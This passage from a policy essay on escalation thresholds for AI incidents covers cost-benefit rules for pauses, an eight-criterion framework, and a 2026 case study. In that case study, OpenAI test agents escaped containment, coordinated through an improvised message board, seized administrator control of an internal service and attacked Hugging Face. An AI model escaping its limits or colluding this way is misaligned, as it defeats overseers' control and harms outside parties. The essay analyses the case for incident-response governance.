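The totals are unrealistically large because the example has 100 potential billion-dollar disasters in a year, but the comparison doesn't depend on the number of events. With an inquiry, an otherwise ruinous policy pays for itself but misses nine more real dangers. The inquiry would help less if the investigators relied on the same logs and assumptions as the automated test, because they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

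An inquiry also takes time, and an attack in progress may do its damage first, but a very short pause can prevent that. If a 20-day halt costs $100 million, a one-day pause costs about $5 million, and the threshold for pausing falls to 1 in 200. An alarm that is right 1.8 percent of the time would justify that pause if at least three in ten of the real dangers would otherwise do their damage that day. That is plausible for a network intrusion but not for a model that gives bad medical advice. Mowshowitz's view that the government should halt first and argue afterwards is therefore much easier to support for a day than for a month. OpenAI's internal rule, which pauses suspicious activity unless staff can clear it within 30 minutes, applies the same logic on a smaller scale.

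### Losses without a ceiling

The $1 billion in these laws is a minimum, but *L* in the rule should be the average loss, which can be much larger. An attack that kills 10,000 people is a loss of $137 billion at the value per life used earlier, so a halt that costs $100 million is worthwhile if it prevents at least about a 1 in 1,370 chance of such an attack. The virus model from the discussion of stop orders has a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack, so halting it is well worthwhile if the halt gives the developer time to repair its safeguards.

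As *L* grows, *C*/*L* approaches zero. If humanity's survival is given infinite value, any chance of extinction, however small, justifies any halt. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed thief who promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. The same argument can also justify not halting, since the halted model might have helped prevent a different catastrophe. Nobody can estimate either chance when it is as small as one in a trillion, so the rule gives no usable answer.

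A very large but finite tail of losses causes less trouble. Suppose the chance of losing at least $1 billion is 1 in 1,000, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. Each tenfold band then adds about $2.3 million to the expected loss. The five bands from $1 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, add up to about $11.5 million. That would justify several $2 million investigations but not a $100 million halt. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing exactly $1 billion would not justify even one investigation. The answer changes if the largest losses are more likely than this pattern implies, as many people who work on AI safety believe.

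When a loss might be irreversible, the assumption that nobody learns by waiting matters more. Officials cannot reverse a mass poisoning the way they can lift a mistaken pause. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversibility gives extra value to choices that keep options open. Their argument supports a temporary restriction while evidence comes in, but gives much less support to a permanent ban, which also closes off options. For an official facing a claim of unlimited harm, a sensible minimum is to require some evidence of how the harm would come about, such as a test result or an actual escape. Otherwise an official could stop any model by describing a frightening enough harm.

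### Duties that rise step by step

Graduated duties become heavier as the evidence of danger becomes stronger. They answer most of the objections to early triggers, because weak evidence leads only to a light duty. After a false alarm, a company has to write a report rather than halt its work. Companies also have less reason to avoid looking for danger, and a hostile official with weak evidence can obtain information but cannot stop anything.

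The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows what can happen without such steps. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Within weeks President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine also seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. The government stopped the campaign in December. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have produced and stored the vaccine on the evidence from Fort Dix and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone.

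Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it "has caused or could cause" severe disruption or financial loss, among other things. The organisation can therefore report an incident before it understands what happened, and has to provide more detail only later, as it learns more.

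A case can sit on a low step for years, as the ignition-switch complaints did at NHTSA, so each step needs a deadline by which somebody either moves the case up or closes it and records why. Some dangers develop too fast for step-by-step escalation. Someone who steals a copy of a model could use it before an inquiry is finished, so a few events should trigger a heavy duty immediately.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI developers have not settled on a consistent way to escalate risks in their safety frameworks, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

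### Eight criteria for escalating an AI incident

The most detailed proposal for such thresholds is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, an April 2026 paper by Francesca Gomez and five co-authors. It addresses when an incident in one country should involve others, which is a narrower problem than domestic law covers, but its method can be used for any set of duties that increase in stages. The paper narrows 27 possible criteria to eight, which an assessor applies in order.

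| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Go on | Discard, if the assessor is fairly confident |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Go on | Discard |
| 3. Has an immediate-escalation condition been met? | Escalate | Go on |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the linked events together | Assess it alone |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Go on |
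| 6. Does its spread call for action across borders? | Escalate, or in milder cases alert | Go on |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have effects abroad? | Escalate | Go on |
| 8. Does a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

The framework is also graduated, since an alert only shares information or offers help, while escalation mobilises other governments. An assessor who doubts that AI caused an incident keeps the case open while gathering evidence. The paper acknowledges that waiting may let avoidable harm spread, but escalating on weak evidence may cause needless alarm and reduce trust in the process.

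The third question contains the three unconditional triggers: weapons help, stolen weights and loss of control. The trigger for stolen weights applies only if the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, and only until someone confirms that the theft is contained. A company would therefore not face an international alarm over a copy it has already recovered.

The model for these triggers is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For anything else, a country asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. This combination is worth copying because the list removes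 argument about the clearest cases and the questions can cover a disease nobody has seen before.

The fourth question is based on a financial rule in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to check every month whether smaller computer failures share a cause. If failures with the same cause within six months would together count as a major incident, the bank has to treat them as one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes shorter periods for AI: about 30 days if the incidents share a technical cause such as the same model or software component, 60 days if they share a setting or group of users, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. The longer periods allow time for evidence to come from several companies.

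The team tested the criteria on ten real incidents. The criteria led to escalation for five, including an espionage campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, and to alerts for two. The assessors discarded the other three. The criteria worked best on separate, severe events with a traceable link to AI, and the near-miss question worked well for a security hole that researchers found before criminals did.

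They worked much less well on psychological harm. The severity scale measures things like injuries and money, so distress among a large number of users may never reach its fourth level. A continuing harm also satisfies the question about spread for as long as it lasts, so the alarm would stay on permanently. The time limits can also expire too soon, since investigators linked the parts of one Russian influence campaign only months or years after they happened.

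The paper is also inconsistent in places. It says the severity question caught a wave of sexual deepfakes, then reports that the deepfakes didn't reach the required level and were escalated because they spread across borders. It excludes no field from its scope, yet the team discarded a military targeting case during testing because it was military. These inconsistencies suggest the framework was still changing while the team tested it.

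Ten cases can show where the rules fail, but they can't provide the two rates that the base-rate calculation needs. The team chose the incidents for variety and already knew their outcomes. Nobody has tested the criteria on a large set of ordinary events to see how many false alarms they produce, or asked officials to apply them under time pressure. The paper recommends exercises with governments and companies, and Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that somebody first needs to map who can observe which data, and when.

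For future work, the paper suggests that the evidence needed for escalation should depend on how reversible the harm is and how far it could spread. This resembles the *C*/*L* rule, under which a larger potential loss justifies acting on weaker evidence.

### The Hugging Face attack on a five-step ladder

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because OpenAI's technical report dates both the warning signs and the company's decisions. Consider a simple ladder with one trigger for each duty:

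- **Log** an agent's attempt to get past a limit on its access.
- **Report** an attempt that succeeds.
- **Investigate** if it happens again, or if agents work together to do it.
- **Restrict** the agents' tools and access if they take control of a system meant to contain them.
- **Halt** that kind of work if containment has failed and nobody can show that the fault is fixed.

| Step | First event that meets the trigger | What OpenAI knew or did |
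|---|---|---|
| Log | May 8: an agent tries and fails to reach the internet | Reconstructed the event in its later investigation |
| Report | May 26: agents reach the internet | An internal team noticed disallowed access at around that time |
| Investigate | May 26: the agents had shared information through an improvised message board | Responders looked into an alert on June 27 and advised that the run need not stop |
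| Restrict | June 26: agents gain administrator control of an internal software service | Found this on July 5, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| Halt | July 5: a serious failure of containment comes to light | Added protections and resumed the tests on July 7 |

The agents found another way out on July 8, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. The duty to report would have begun on May 26, 46 days before the peak started. Even SB 53's slow 15-day deadline would then have expired on June 10, a month before the attack. Counted from the June 27 alert, the same deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

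An early report might have helped most inside OpenAI. A team had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how important it was. A duty to tell the state would have forced somebody senior to read about it. California's officials might have done little with a report of an internal event that had hurt nobody, since they would have had no rule for when to investigate.

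The halt is the highest step on the ladder, but it is the easiest to justify with the *C*/*L* rule because stopping internal tests takes no product away from customers. If a two-week halt cost $1 million and the possible loss was $1 billion, the halt would have been worthwhile if the chance of that loss exceeded 1 in 1,000. By July 5 the agents had already broken out of their limits more than once, so the chance of serious damage was arguably above that. A ladder should therefore rank duties by what they cost in the case at hand, so that a halt to a test can have a lower trigger than a restriction on a popular product.

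These events were harder to judge at the time than they seem in hindsight. The June 27 alert was for a scan of the internal network, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. If staff had stopped every test after such an alert, they would probably have stopped many for no reason. Even so, OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

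Several decisions would still depend on judgement, such as whether the escapes of May and June had the same cause. They involved the same software service but different flaws, and they happened 31 days apart, outside the 30-day period that Gomez and her co-authors propose for technical causes. The two escapes would count as a pattern under their 90-day period for shared behaviour.

Loss of control is just as open to interpretation. The paper's summary describes a system that has "evaded the control" of its developer, and the agents had clearly done that by July 8. The paper's detailed question is whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't know for about 11 days.

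The most difficult judgement came on July 7, when OpenAI had to decide whether its repairs were good enough to resume. The company had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found one it had missed. A ladder can require the developer to show that a fault is fixed and somebody outside the team to agree, but meeting those requirements doesn't show how many other faults remain.
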